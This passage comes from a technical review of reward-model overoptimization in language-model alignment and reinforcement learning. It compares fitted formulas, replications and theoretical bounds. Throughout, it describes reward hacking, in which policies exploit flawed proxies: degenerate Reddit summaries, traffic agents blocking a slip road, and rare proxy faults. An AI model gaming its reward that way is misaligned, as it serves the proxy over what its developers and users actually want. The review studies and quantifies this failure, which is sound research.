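It is not surprising that the other two tied, because a quadratic with a free constant can follow the logarithmic curve to within about 5% of the peak gain, from a quarter of the distance to the peak to twice the distance to the peak. If training raised the win rate by 30 percentage points, the curves would differ by at most about 1.5 points, which is less than the standard error of about 3 points for a win rate near 50% on 256 prompts. Seven penalty strengths also give only seven final policies for each loss and model size, or 35 data points with the four intermediate checkpoints from each run.

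The choice of formula matters much more to a developer who has to predict the peak from early measurements. Suppose the true curve follows the best-of-n formula, and the developer measures it perfectly at a quarter and at half of the distance to the peak. The logarithmic formula can fit both points exactly, but it then puts the peak at almost 12 times the true distance. If the true curve is logarithmic and the developer fits the best-of-n formula instead, the predicted peak is at 56% of the true distance, and stopping there would still capture 88% of the available gain. A developer who doesn't know which formula applies should therefore prefer the best-of-n formula. Rafailov and colleagues report no test on new measurements like the one at 60,000 samples.

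Their gold standard also differs from the original one. It is a win rate, bounded between 0 and 100%, so its α and β are not comparable with coefficients for an unbounded gold reward. People chose the preferred summaries in the training data, but GPT-4 judged the results, so some of the decline could come from differences between human and GPT-4 judgments. The 2022 design avoided this problem by using one gold model both to label the training data and to score the results.

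### The same shape without a reward model to exploit

Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they plotted the win rate against an estimate of the square root of KL(π_init ‖ π), which reverses the direction of the divergence by swapping the two policies. They also found it in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with either DPO or SLiC on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers.

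However, adding a length correction to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate. The corrected policy did worse than the ordinary one at small KL divergences, and it still overoptimized. KL divergence behaved like a state variable when Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, but it seems to lose that property when the training objective changes in other ways.

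Training in these runs used only stored responses, so the decline cannot come from a reward model that scores the policy's unfamiliar responses too highly. Rafailov and colleagues point instead to the many responses whose probabilities the loss leaves unconstrained. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, and two contradictory comparisons, one in which A beat B and one in which B beat A. If the initial policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the new policy also gives them equal probability. The loss is the same whether A and B share all the probability or almost all of it goes to C, which nobody has judged.

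The researchers tested this idea by training a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, using three demonstrations and a single comparison. Under all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to paths that were not in the training data. So one cannot tell from a curve's rise and fall which mechanism produced it, and a remedy that works for PPO may not work for DPO.

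### Open models and noisy labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) stayed closer to the original design but used public models. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a public testbed for research on human feedback. In most experiments the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human labelers often disagree at about that rate.

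With noisy labels, the same curve shape appeared under both optimizers. For best-of-n, gold reward depended on proxy size and the amount of data much as it had in the 2022 study. For PPO, the researchers varied only the amount of data, and the decline again worsened as they optimized further. They call the reproduction qualitative and did not refit the formulas.

With clean labels, the researchers found the best-of-n decline hard to see. Their compute limited them to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, which took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. This result is consistent with the best-of-n formula, because a small enough β puts the peak beyond 8.4 nats, but it does not confirm the formula, since a curve that never fell would look the same over that range.

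Averaging their results also hides large differences between individual proxies. They trained five proxies with 44 million parameters on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which affects the initial values of the final layer and the order of the data. Under best-of-n, some led to overoptimization and others did not. A developer who trains one reward model therefore cannot rely on coefficients taken from another of the same size.

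The decline in gold reward can also disappear when the score combines several proxies. Coste and colleagues gave each response the lowest of five proxies' scores, so a response scored well only if all five scores were high. Under best-of-n, gold reward did not decline up to n = 12,500, with or without label noise. Under PPO, using the lowest score reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

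Studies estimate KL divergence differently, so their distances may not be comparable. The usual estimate in a PPO run would be the average of log(π/π_init) over sampled responses, but it is noisy and can be negative. Coste and colleagues instead averaged half the square of the logarithm. The two quantities nearly agree for small changes in the policy but can differ widely for large ones, because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. If they applied their formula to whole responses, as they write it, a plotted value of 150 corresponds to a true divergence of at most about 17 nats, and any α and β fitted to their graphs can't be compared with coefficients fitted to ordinary KL divergence.

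Wolf and colleagues' retraining experiments also showed the rise and fall, but they are not fully independent of this study. They used the same gold model, policies from the same Pythia family and, for the smaller proxies, a starting checkpoint that Coste and colleagues had published.

### Accuracy as a predictor of the curve

Later results mostly count against Gao and colleagues' conjecture that a proxy's test loss alone determines how well it holds up under optimization. Of Coste and colleagues' five 44-million-parameter proxies, the one with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized, while some with lower losses were. The losses differed only slightly, so this shows at most that loss cannot rank very similar proxies.

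Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same relation in direct alignment, where one can use a policy's probabilities to predict which of two responses a labeler preferred. Under DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of these predictions had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but it came entirely from differences between model sizes. Training loss did not predict the win rate any better.

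*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a related mismatch in creative writing. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its verdict, and some versions, called "thinking" judges, reason at length first. Thinking judges agreed with the gold labels more often than judges that gave only an answer. But when each kind supplied the rewards for online DPO, which collects new comparisons from the policy as it trains, policies trained with answer-only judges usually reached a higher peak Elo rating. Some partly trained thinking judges also produced better policies than fully trained ones.

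The conjecture could still be right for large differences, such as between a proxy trained on 2,000 comparisons and one trained on 90,000. But for reward models of similar quality, or of different kinds, measuring accuracy in advance seems a poor substitute for running the optimization and measuring the gold reward.

### How the highest gain grows with the data

The 97% to 99% fit that Aouad and colleagues reported is for how the highest gold reward depends on the amount of data, not for how gold reward changes with distance. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then paired the responses within each prompt, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in all.

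The researchers varied the amount of data by adding prompts while keeping the number of comparisons per prompt fixed, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered all 1,000. The results may therefore depend as much on the variety of prompts as on the number of comparisons.

For each proxy, the researchers drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and calculated the gold reward for values of n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats. They recorded the highest gain over the initial policy and fitted

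highest gain = a + b √(log M)

to ten proxies at a time, where M is the number of comparisons.

| Best-of-n, clean labels | R² for √(log M) |
|---|---|
| 0.6-billion-parameter proxies | 0.992 |
| 1.7-billion-parameter proxies | 0.989 |
| 4-billion-parameter proxies | 0.972 |

Sampling the labels at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula changed about a third of them and lowered the fits for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter proxies to between 0.947 and 0.963. The claimed fit of 97% to 99% therefore applies only to labels without noise.

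The experiment clearly rules out growth with √M and linear growth, which had R² values of only 0.803 and 0.571 for the smallest proxies with clean labels. But log M fit those proxies practically as well as the proposed √(log M), with an R² of 0.990, and it fit slightly better with noisy labels, at 0.954 against 0.951. Neither difference was statistically significant. When a and b can be chosen freely, √(log M) and log M are almost the same curve from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. If they agree at both ends of that range, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. For the larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) did fit significantly better than log M.

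Aouad and colleagues obtained similar results when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which gives each of the 8,192 responses a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. This imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but it can only reweight responses that the initial policy produced. They trained no policies, so the experiment does not cover the long distances from the initial policy that PPO can reach.

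It also provides little information about overoptimization itself. The written analysis uses only the highest point of each curve and leaves out whether gold reward fell or levelled off afterwards. If gold reward was still rising at n = 8,192 for the larger datasets, the highest recorded gain is the value where the search ended, not a true peak. Even when a curve has a true peak, its height determines only α²/4β, one combination of the best-of-n coefficients, and not α/2β, the distance at which the peak occurs. A developer could use such a law to estimate how much more data would help, but not to decide when to stop optimizing.

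### Abrupt drops in agents with hand-written rewards

The experiments described so far all concern language models and feedback from comparisons. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022) studied reinforcement-learning agents in four simulations: road traffic, the response to an epidemic, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards by hand, trained agents on them, and then scored the agents with the reward they intended. They usually plotted the results against the size of the agent's network, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

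As networks grew, the true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies. For four of them, it dropped suddenly at some threshold size, which the researchers call a phase transition. In one traffic simulation, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. The true objective was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks let the controlled cars merge and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the controlled cars on the slip road permanently, which kept the motorway fast but ruined the commute of everyone held back.

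The proxies were not obviously bad. In most of the cases the researchers checked, proxy and true reward correlated positively across simulated runs, even for agents that had learned to exploit the proxy. Whether true reward fell also depended on whether the researchers varied network size or training time. In Riverraid, a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement caused no drop in true reward as networks grew. But when the researchers trained a single agent on that proxy for longer, its true reward rose and then declined, much as in the curves of Gao and colleagues.

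The 2022 formulas concern distance, not network size, so these results do not directly refute them. Two agents on either side of a threshold may behave so differently that the KL divergence between them is large. The same drop could then look gradual if plotted against distance, which Pan and colleagues did not do.

They tested whether distance could identify the bad agents. In the traffic and epidemic simulations, they measured how far other agents' action probabilities differed from those of one trusted agent, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, two measures related to KL divergence. They scored three detectors based on these distances by how often a randomly chosen bad agent was further from the trusted agent than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence scored 89% on one traffic task but only 45% on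 the epidemic simulation, and each detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. Distance from a good policy therefore did not determine the true reward in these simulations, although the test compared separately trained agents rather than points along one training run.

Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to keep machine-learning systems safe, because the trend before a threshold gives little warning of what comes after it. Both 2022 formulas are smooth, so neither can represent a sudden drop.

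### What recurs across the studies

In the language-model studies, gold quality usually rises and then falls as optimization continues. This happened with models from different developers, with clean and noisy labels, and with PPO, best-of-n and direct alignment. The main exceptions are the largest IPO models, Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments with clean labels, and scores that combine several proxies.

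The coefficients do not carry over from one study to another, partly because the studies measure gold quality in different units (standard deviations, win rates or Elo points) and estimate distance in different ways. The effect of policy size also varies. A larger policy made almost no difference to overoptimization in the original experiments, reduced it in direct alignment, and often lowered the true reward in the simulations of Pan and colleagues. None of the language-model experiments in the table trained a policy on long chains of reasoning or on tasks that take many actions, so applying the formulas to those settings would be an extrapolation.

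| Study and setup | Gold standard | Optimizer | Formula tested | Shape: does gold quality rise, then fall? | Exact form and coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: GPT-3 policies, written instructions | 6-billion-parameter reward model | Best-of-n, PPO | d(α − βd) for best-of-n, d(α − β log d) for PPO | Yes | Form differs by optimizer; coefficients vary with proxy size |
| Rafailov and colleagues: Pythia policies, Reddit summaries | GPT-4 win rate | DPO, IPO, SLiC | d(α − β log d), against quadratics in d and in KL | Yes, but little or no fall for the largest IPO models | Logarithmic formula ties with the quadratic in d |
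| Coste and colleagues: Pythia policy, written instructions | 7-billion-parameter reward model | Best-of-n, PPO | None | Yes with noisy labels; hard to see for best-of-n with clean ones | Not fitted; best-of-n curves differ between random seeds |
| Aouad and colleagues: Qwen responses to chat prompts | 70-billion-parameter reward model | Best-of-n, exponential tilting | a + b√(log M), for the highest gain only | Fall not reported in the analysis | √(log M) and log M nearly tie for the smallest proxies |
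| Pan and colleagues: agents in four simulations | Hand-written true reward | Several reinforcement-learning algorithms | None | True reward falls with network size for five of nine proxies | Four of the five drops are abrupt |

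## How much of the curve can be derived mathematically

A short argument in probability theory explains why gold reward rises roughly in proportion to the distance d. The fall is harder to explain. Several theories show that it can happen, but none discussed here derives the fitted coefficient β from how reward models learn.

### Why the gain grows with distance

Suppose that the gold rewards of the initial policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a new policy is at most K nats from the initial one, Aouad and colleagues prove that it can raise the average gold reward by at most σ√(2K). The proof uses the entropy inequality, which holds for any two distributions P and Q and any function f:

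average of f under P ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log(average of e^f under Q)

To see why, multiply each probability under Q by e^f and rescale so that they sum to 1. The KL divergence of P from this new distribution equals the right-hand side minus the left, and a KL divergence is never negative. The bound then takes four steps:

1. Let P be the new policy, Q the initial one and R the gold reward. Choose f = t(R − μ) for some positive number t, so that the left-hand side is t times the gain.
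2. For normal rewards, the average of e^(t(R − μ)) under Q is e^(t²σ²/2), so the logarithm on the right is t²σ²/2.
3. Dividing by t gives: gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
4. This holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where each term equals σ√(K/2), so the gain is at most σ√(2K).

Because K = d², the bound is √2·σ·d, which is a straight line through the origin on an overoptimization graph. A policy that multiplies each response's initial probability by e^(tR), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, reaches this line exactly, so the bound cannot be tightened.

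Best-of-n sampling comes close to the bound if the proxy is perfect. With σ = 1, the best of 1,000 draws has an expected gold reward of 3.24, compared with a bound of 3.44.

| n | d | Expected best of n draws | Bound √2·d | Expected best divided by d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 1.28 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 1.33 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 4.27 | 4.47 | 1.35 |

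In the last column, the gain per unit of distance rises slightly, whereas in the fitted best-of-n formula it falls by β for every unit of d. If gold rewards are normal, β must therefore come entirely from the proxy's faults. But real gold rewards are only roughly normal. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found negative skew in all four, so very good responses were rarer than very bad ones. Even with a perfect proxy, a short upper tail makes returns diminish, though it never makes gold reward fall, so some of the fitted β may come from the short tail.

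The bound also limits the coefficients. Gao and colleagues scaled their gold scores to a variance of 1, so if those scores were normal, α in the best-of-n formula could not exceed √2, or about 1.41. The reinforcement-learning formula exceeds the bound near the origin because its slope there is infinite. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4, it exceeds the bound at every distance below about 0.36, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.13 nats.

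This objection doesn't depend on normality. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar bound of W√(K/2) on the gain when rewards lie within a range of width W. This bound also rules out an infinite slope in d, but it stops being useful at larger distances. A win rate that starts at 50% can rise by at most 50 percentage points, and the bound already allows that much when K is half a nat.

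### When the best-of-n distance is exact

The distances in the table come from the best-of-n formula, which is exact if ties have probability zero and an upper bound otherwise. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula's error eventually grows at least as fast as log(nε), where ε is the initial policy's probability of the response with the highest proxy score. If ε is 1%, for example, the true divergence cannot exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. They report that Youssef Mroueh (2024) extended the upper bound to models with continuous outputs, such as diffusion models.

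Overstating K doesn't invalidate the square-root bound, because it only raises the ceiling on the gain. It matters more for fitted coefficients, because it stretches the curve to the right, which tends to make both α and β too small. It cannot turn a rise into a fall, since the points stay in the same order. Beirami and colleagues offer a better estimator that needs only n and the initial policy's probability of the selected response. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support their conjecture that this estimator never understates the divergence on average, but they have no proof.

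### How much gain the comparisons can support

The square-root bound assumes nothing about how the policy learned which responses are good. Aouad and colleagues add a limit that depends on M, the number of comparisons in the training data. Their model makes four assumptions:

- The possible responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ.
- Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p, independently of the others.
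- Whoever chooses the pairs to compare knows neither the rewards nor which prompt will come up later.
- The initial policy chooses without any information about rewards.

Any policy that learns from the comparisons and stays within K nats then satisfies

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The data term comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data carry no information about any other response, so choosing one has an expected gain of zero. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best suitable response among those compared. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are suitable, and the logarithm comes from the expected maximum of that many normal draws.

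Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can achieve a gain of this order. They take about √(2M) responses and rank them completely by comparing every pair once. The policy then draws a random subset of the suitable responses, as large as the KL budget allows, and picks the highest-ranked one. For large budgets, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. Noisy labels do not change the order of growth, but with limited data they reduce the guaranteed gain by a factor that depends on the noise.

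They advise developers to let the KL budget K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and they warn that a larger one risks overoptimization. For the 90,000 comparisons in the original experiments, the data term is 12.1 nats if p = 1, 7.5 nats if p = 0.01 and 5.2 nats if p = 0.001. Nobody knows what p would be for a real language model, so the advice covers how the budget should grow with the data but not how large it should be.

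The independence assumption is the model's main weakness. It means that a comparison helps rank only the two responses compared and provides no information about any others. Reward models are useful because they generalize from features such as accuracy and tone to responses nobody has compared. The theorem represents this ability only through p.

The theorem also does not predict the decline in gold reward. The proxy in the proof is each response's expected gold reward given the comparisons. With this proxy, the policy's average proxy reward and average gold reward are equal at every distance, so the model's curve rises and then levels off, and further optimization cannot lower gold reward. The warning that a larger budget risks overoptimization is sensible, but it rests on other evidence.

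### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can go wrong. Gao and colleagues use the scheme to interpret their coefficients:

- Regressional: the proxy is the true value plus noise, so selecting for high scores partly selects for noise.
- Extremal: optimization reaches unusual cases, where the relation between proxy and true value is weaker than in ordinary ones or even reversed.
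- Causal: the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality without causing it. Informative answers may tend to be long, for instance, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
- Adversarial: the policy actively manipulates the proxy.

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial failures, and they expected causal failures to look similar to regressional ones in their data. That leaves regressional and extremal failures to explain the shape of the curve.

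### Why noise alone cannot turn the curve down

For the regressional case there is an exact result. Let the proxy score be X + Z, where X is the gold reward and Z is independent noise. If both are normal, a response with proxy score s has an expected gold reward of

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Gao and colleagues prove this, and show that it holds approximately for noise that isn't normal if the noise stays within a narrow range. The fraction at the end is the share of a score's excess over the average that reflects real quality. If the gold reward and the noise both have a variance of 1, this share is one half, so a response with a proxy score 4 points above average is expected to have a gold reward only 2 points above average.

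The proxy scores in this example have a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 1,000 samples has a proxy score about 4.58 above average. Its expected gold reward is 2.29 above average, compared with 3.24 under a perfect proxy. The noise reduces the gain by 29% at every n.

Each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, however high the proxy score already is. The gold reward therefore falls short of the proxy score, but since raising n never lowers the expected proxy score, it never lowers the expected gold reward either. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline they measured must come from a different kind of noise or failure.

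Gao and colleagues use this result to interpret α. The proxy reward grows roughly linearly in d, so they take the difference between its slope and α as the amount of regressional error. But that difference depends on the proxy's units. In the example, halving every proxy score would make the two slopes equal without changing best-of-n's choices. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies after the experiments, so the difference may partly reflect how well the rescaling worked.

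The reading is weaker still for reinforcement learning, where α is not a slope. Measuring KL divergence in bits instead of nats changes α to about 0.83(α + 0.18β), whereas in the best-of-n formula it rescales α and β separately. Since the new α in reinforcement learning depends on both old coefficients, α cannot measure one kind of failure on its own.

Gao and colleagues expect β to come mostly from extremal failures, and they take its decrease in larger proxies as a sign that those reward models are more robust. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not test it.

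### A parabola from an overextended rule

For best-of-n, the curve depends only on the average gold reward of responses at each percentile of proxy score. If that average rises all the way to the top percentile, gold reward can never fall as n grows. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every response correctly. Gold reward can fall only if the responses with the highest proxy scores are worse on average than some with lower scores.

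Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate how this could happen. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. For a toy calculation, suppose that an answer's length L, measured in standard deviations from the average, is normally distributed. The proxy rewards L, but the gold reward is aL − bL²/2, which rises until L = a/b and then falls.

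The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's initial probability by e^(tL) and rescales, with t growing as the penalty weakens. For a normal distribution, this raises the average of L by t, leaves its spread unchanged and costs K = t²/2 nats. The average of L is therefore √2·d, and the gain in gold reward is

at − bt²/2 = √2·a·d − b·d².

This is exactly the fitted best-of-n formula, with α = √2·a and β = b. In this toy model, α measures how well the exploited feature tracks quality among ordinary responses, and β measures how quickly it stops tracking quality. A larger reward model might have a smaller β because it has learned more about where the feature stops tracking quality.

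The calculation does not derive β, because it assumes b. It also doesn't explain why the parabola fitted best-of-n in the experiments while the logarithmic formula fitted PPO. The calculation gives a parabola for the ideal solution to the penalized training problem, which is the solution PPO is meant to approach.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) locates the peak without assuming a parabola. The paper studies soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and favours those with high proxy scores without always taking the top one. As the preference for high scores strengthens, the average gold reward peaks where the covariance between gold reward and proxy percentile averages zero across sets of draws. The covariance within each set is computed using the selection weights. In the length example, the corresponding covariance is a − bt,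 which reaches zero at the peak, t = a/b. The peak therefore depends on how the proxy correlates with gold reward among the responses being favoured at that point, and cannot be located from their correlation among the initial policy's responses.

### One peak or several

Khalaf and colleagues also claim to have proved that, for best-of-n and some related methods, the average of any bounded gold reward has at most one turning point. The curve can therefore only rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

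As stated, the theorem is false. Let u be a response's proxy percentile, from 0 to 1, and let its gold reward be u − 0.8u¹⁰ + 0.2u¹⁰⁰, which is bounded and never negative. Under best-of-n, the average of u^k is n/(n + k), so the average gold reward is

n/(n + 1) − 0.8n/(n + 10) + 0.2n/(n + 100).

This is 0.43 at n = 1, rises to 0.58 at n = 4, falls to 0.36 near n = 120, and rises again to 0.39 by n = 1,000, so it has two turning points. The proof relies on a theorem about how often an average can change sign as a parameter varies. That theorem requires the function being averaged to stay fixed, but here the function changes with n.

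A weaker claim does hold. If gold reward rises and then falls as proxy percentile increases, its average under best-of-n has at most one peak as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues built such a case from 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy that matched the gold reward except among the proxy's highest-scoring responses, where the relation was reversed. The average gold reward rose and then collapsed, as expected.

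This argument explains a single peak by assuming a single peak at a lower level. It cannot guarantee one for every prompt. For the riddle about something full of holes that still holds water, for instance, gold scores rose, dropped and then recovered as n grew. The argument also doesn't determine how steep the fall will be.

### Omitted features, rare exploits and constraints

Other theories start from the cause of the proxy's error. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell considered a proxy that omits some features people care about. Gao and colleagues describe the paper as showing that, under certain conditions, the loss of true value is unbounded whatever the optimization method. They add that the curves in some of the 2020 paper's toy environments look very similar to their own. The similarity is encouraging, but it does not determine β for a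 reward model that has learned a distorted version of every feature instead of omitting some.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, examines errors with a heavy tail, where enormous overestimates are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Khalaf and colleagues cite it as showing that RLHF can still produce reward hacking under such errors. A KL penalty offers little protection because it rises too little when a policy makes rare responses more likely. Giving probability w to responses that used to have a tiny probability q adds roughly w·log(1/q) nats to the KL divergence. If the proxy score of such responses grows faster than log(1/q), a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in quality.

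Under best-of-n, a single exploit can be enough. Suppose that one response in 1,000 triggers a fault that earns it the maximum proxy score regardless of its quality, and that the proxy is otherwise perfect. The expected gain is then the chance that none of the n draws triggers the fault, times the gain without it:

| n | Gain without the fault | Gain with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.52 |
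| 100 | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.00 |

Gold reward rises and falls here even though the error is independent of quality. That was impossible with normal noise, because a high score was always at least partly due to quality. The drop is much more abrupt than in the fitted curve. A parabola with the same peak would still retain about four-fifths of the maximum gain at n = 10,000. Averaging over many prompts with exploits of different rarity would smooth the curve. This might explain how jagged curves for individual prompts produce a regular average, though no one has shown that it yields the fitted formula. Errors independent of quality also return average gold reward only to its starting level. Both fitted formulas eventually fall below that level, which requires the favoured responses to be worse than the initial policy's average.

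Jacek Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric account in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which Aouad and colleagues summarize. The account describes an agent by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a many-sided shape, and average reward is a linear function of the frequencies. Proxy and true reward can rise together while the agent moves through the interior. When the agent reaches a face, it has to move along it, and true reward may then fall as proxy reward rises.

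A two-dimensional example shows how the true reward can rise and then fall. Suppose x is how often an agent checks its work and y is how often it pads its answers, both between 0 and 1. The true reward is 2x − y, but the proxy is 2x + y. Starting from zero, the steepest way to raise the proxy increases x twice as fast as y, so the true reward climbs to 1.5 by the time x reaches its limit. After that, only more padding can raise the proxy, and the true reward drops to 1. The resulting curve has a sharp corner at its peak, unlike the smooth fitted curves.

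### Bounds on the damage

Two papers from 2025 bound the regret of best-of-n with an imperfect proxy, meaning how far its average gold reward falls short of the best possible. According to Aminian and colleagues, Audrey Huang and colleagues proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n suffers from overoptimization at large n when the reward model's error stays fixed.

Aminian and colleagues derive an upper bound on regret that levels off as n grows. Roughly, it approaches

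(largest proxy error) × (1/√q₁ + 1/√q₂)

where q₁ is the initial policy's probability of the response that the proxy ranks highest, and q₂ is its probability of the truly best response. For free-form text, this is usually too large to be informative. If the largest error is only 1% of the reward range but each response has a probability of one in a million, the bound is 20 times the range, and regret can never exceed the range itself. The bound also decreases steadily as n grows, so it contains no peak. (Aminian and colleagues call any nonzero proxy error overoptimization, so the term does not imply that gold reward has fallen.)

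*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more drastic result for agents that optimize without staying near an initial policy. It studies objectives that score outcomes instead of actions. The baseline is a policy with no information about its environment or its designer's wishes, such as a randomly initialized network controlling a robot. This policy is useless, but too incompetent to do much harm. A highly capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward function does far worse by the designer's standards, because it may rearrange the world in pursuit of something irrelevant. The paper calls performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between these two levels.

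They report conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective ends up below that threshold, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what is wanted. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. This resembles the rise and fall of gold reward, with capability in place of distance. But the agent in the model knows its environment and maximizes its objective exactly, unlike a policy trained to move a few nats from where it started. The results also do not include a formula for the curve in between.

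| Account | Source of the decline | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Aouad and colleagues | None; the gain levels off | A bound on the gain |
| Normal noise, analysed by Gao and colleagues | None; the gain is a constant fraction of the ideal | An exact shortfall |
| Toy model of answer length | Quality bends down as the exploited feature grows | The fitted best-of-n form, with β assumed |
| Khalaf and colleagues | Gold reward turns down at high proxy percentiles | A single peak, given an extra assumption |
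| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | The proxy omits features | Unbounded loss under certain conditions, and similar curves in toy settings |
| Kwa and colleagues | Rare, very large errors | A possible failure despite a KL penalty, without the fitted form |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Optimization reaches a constraint where the rewards disagree | A point of divergence, without the fitted form |
| Huang and colleagues; Aminian and colleagues | Errors in the proxy | Results on regret, without the fitted form |
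| Marklund and colleagues | Great capability with a fixed objective | Conditions for catastrophe, without the fitted form |

### What a derivation of β would need

In the best-of-n formula, d² is close to log n − 1 for large n, so the term −βd² subtracts about another 2.3β for every tenfold increase in n. With β = 0.2, that is nearly half a standard deviation of gold reward. A derivation would have to explain why this loss grows by a roughly constant amount each time the selected responses become ten times rarer, and calculate that amount from the reward model's training.

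Whatever explains the parabola, it cannot hold indefinitely if gold rewards are normal. Applying the entropy inequality to −R shows that gold reward can then fall by at most σ√(2K), which is also linear in d. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the parabola crosses this lower bound at a distance of about 12, or 146 nats. Best-of-n could never get that far, so the bound does not affect the experiments. The parabola can continue indefinitely only if gold reward has a heavier lower tail, as in the length example, where extremely long answers are extremely bad.

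Reinforcement learning poses a further problem because the same KL divergence can result from very different changes to the policy. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase the KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. A theory of the logarithmic formula would therefore have to describe the changes that PPO tends to make, not just the KL divergence.

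The least explained part is why β falls roughly with the logarithm of the proxy reward model's size. Aouad and colleagues' theorem does not include that size. In the toy model of answer length, the trend would follow if each tenfold increase in parameters removed the same amount of unlearned curvature, but none of these theories explains why it should.

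## Evidence from human raters and deployed systems

A model supplied the gold score in almost every language-model experiment described so far. People are more relevant judges, because developers collect human comparisons to build something people will find good. But human judgments cost money, and raters disagree.

A researcher needs three measurements of each policy to test the formulas with human raters: its distance from the initial policy, its proxy reward, and a score from a standard not used in training. Studies with human raters seldom report all three, and those that do cover only a few policies. Accounts of deployed systems usually omit the distance, so a researcher can use them to show that optimization made something worse, but not to test the formulas.

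### Summaries that labelers stopped preferring

Human raters saw summary quality rise and then fall with optimization two years before Gao and colleagues proposed a formula for this pattern. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train policies against a single proxy reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, varying the KL penalty to control the amount of optimization. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Light optimization raised the policy's win rate. Under stronger optimization, the win rate fell further and further below what the proxy predicted, and eventually the proxy's scores correlated negatively with human preferences.

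One of the overoptimized policies ended up 250 nats from its starting point, a distance d of about 16. Given a post by a Reddit user who said he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics, it produced a summary beginning "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The other printed examples are similar. They usually describe someone doing something "stubbornly", followed by a triple question mark and, at the end, a misspelled plea for help. The researchers note that these summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

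The proxy was unlikely to score such text correctly. It was trained on about 47,000 comparisons, and the most heavily optimized policy in that data was a best-of-63 policy, only 3.2 nats from its starting point. This fits Gao and colleagues' view that the decline comes mostly from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, although the experiment did not distinguish this explanation from others.

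The experiment includes distance, proxy score and an independent standard, so it could in principle test the reinforcement-learning formula. But it provides only one curve, with a handful of points, for one proxy and one policy size. Each additional point would have required another training run and another batch of human comparisons.

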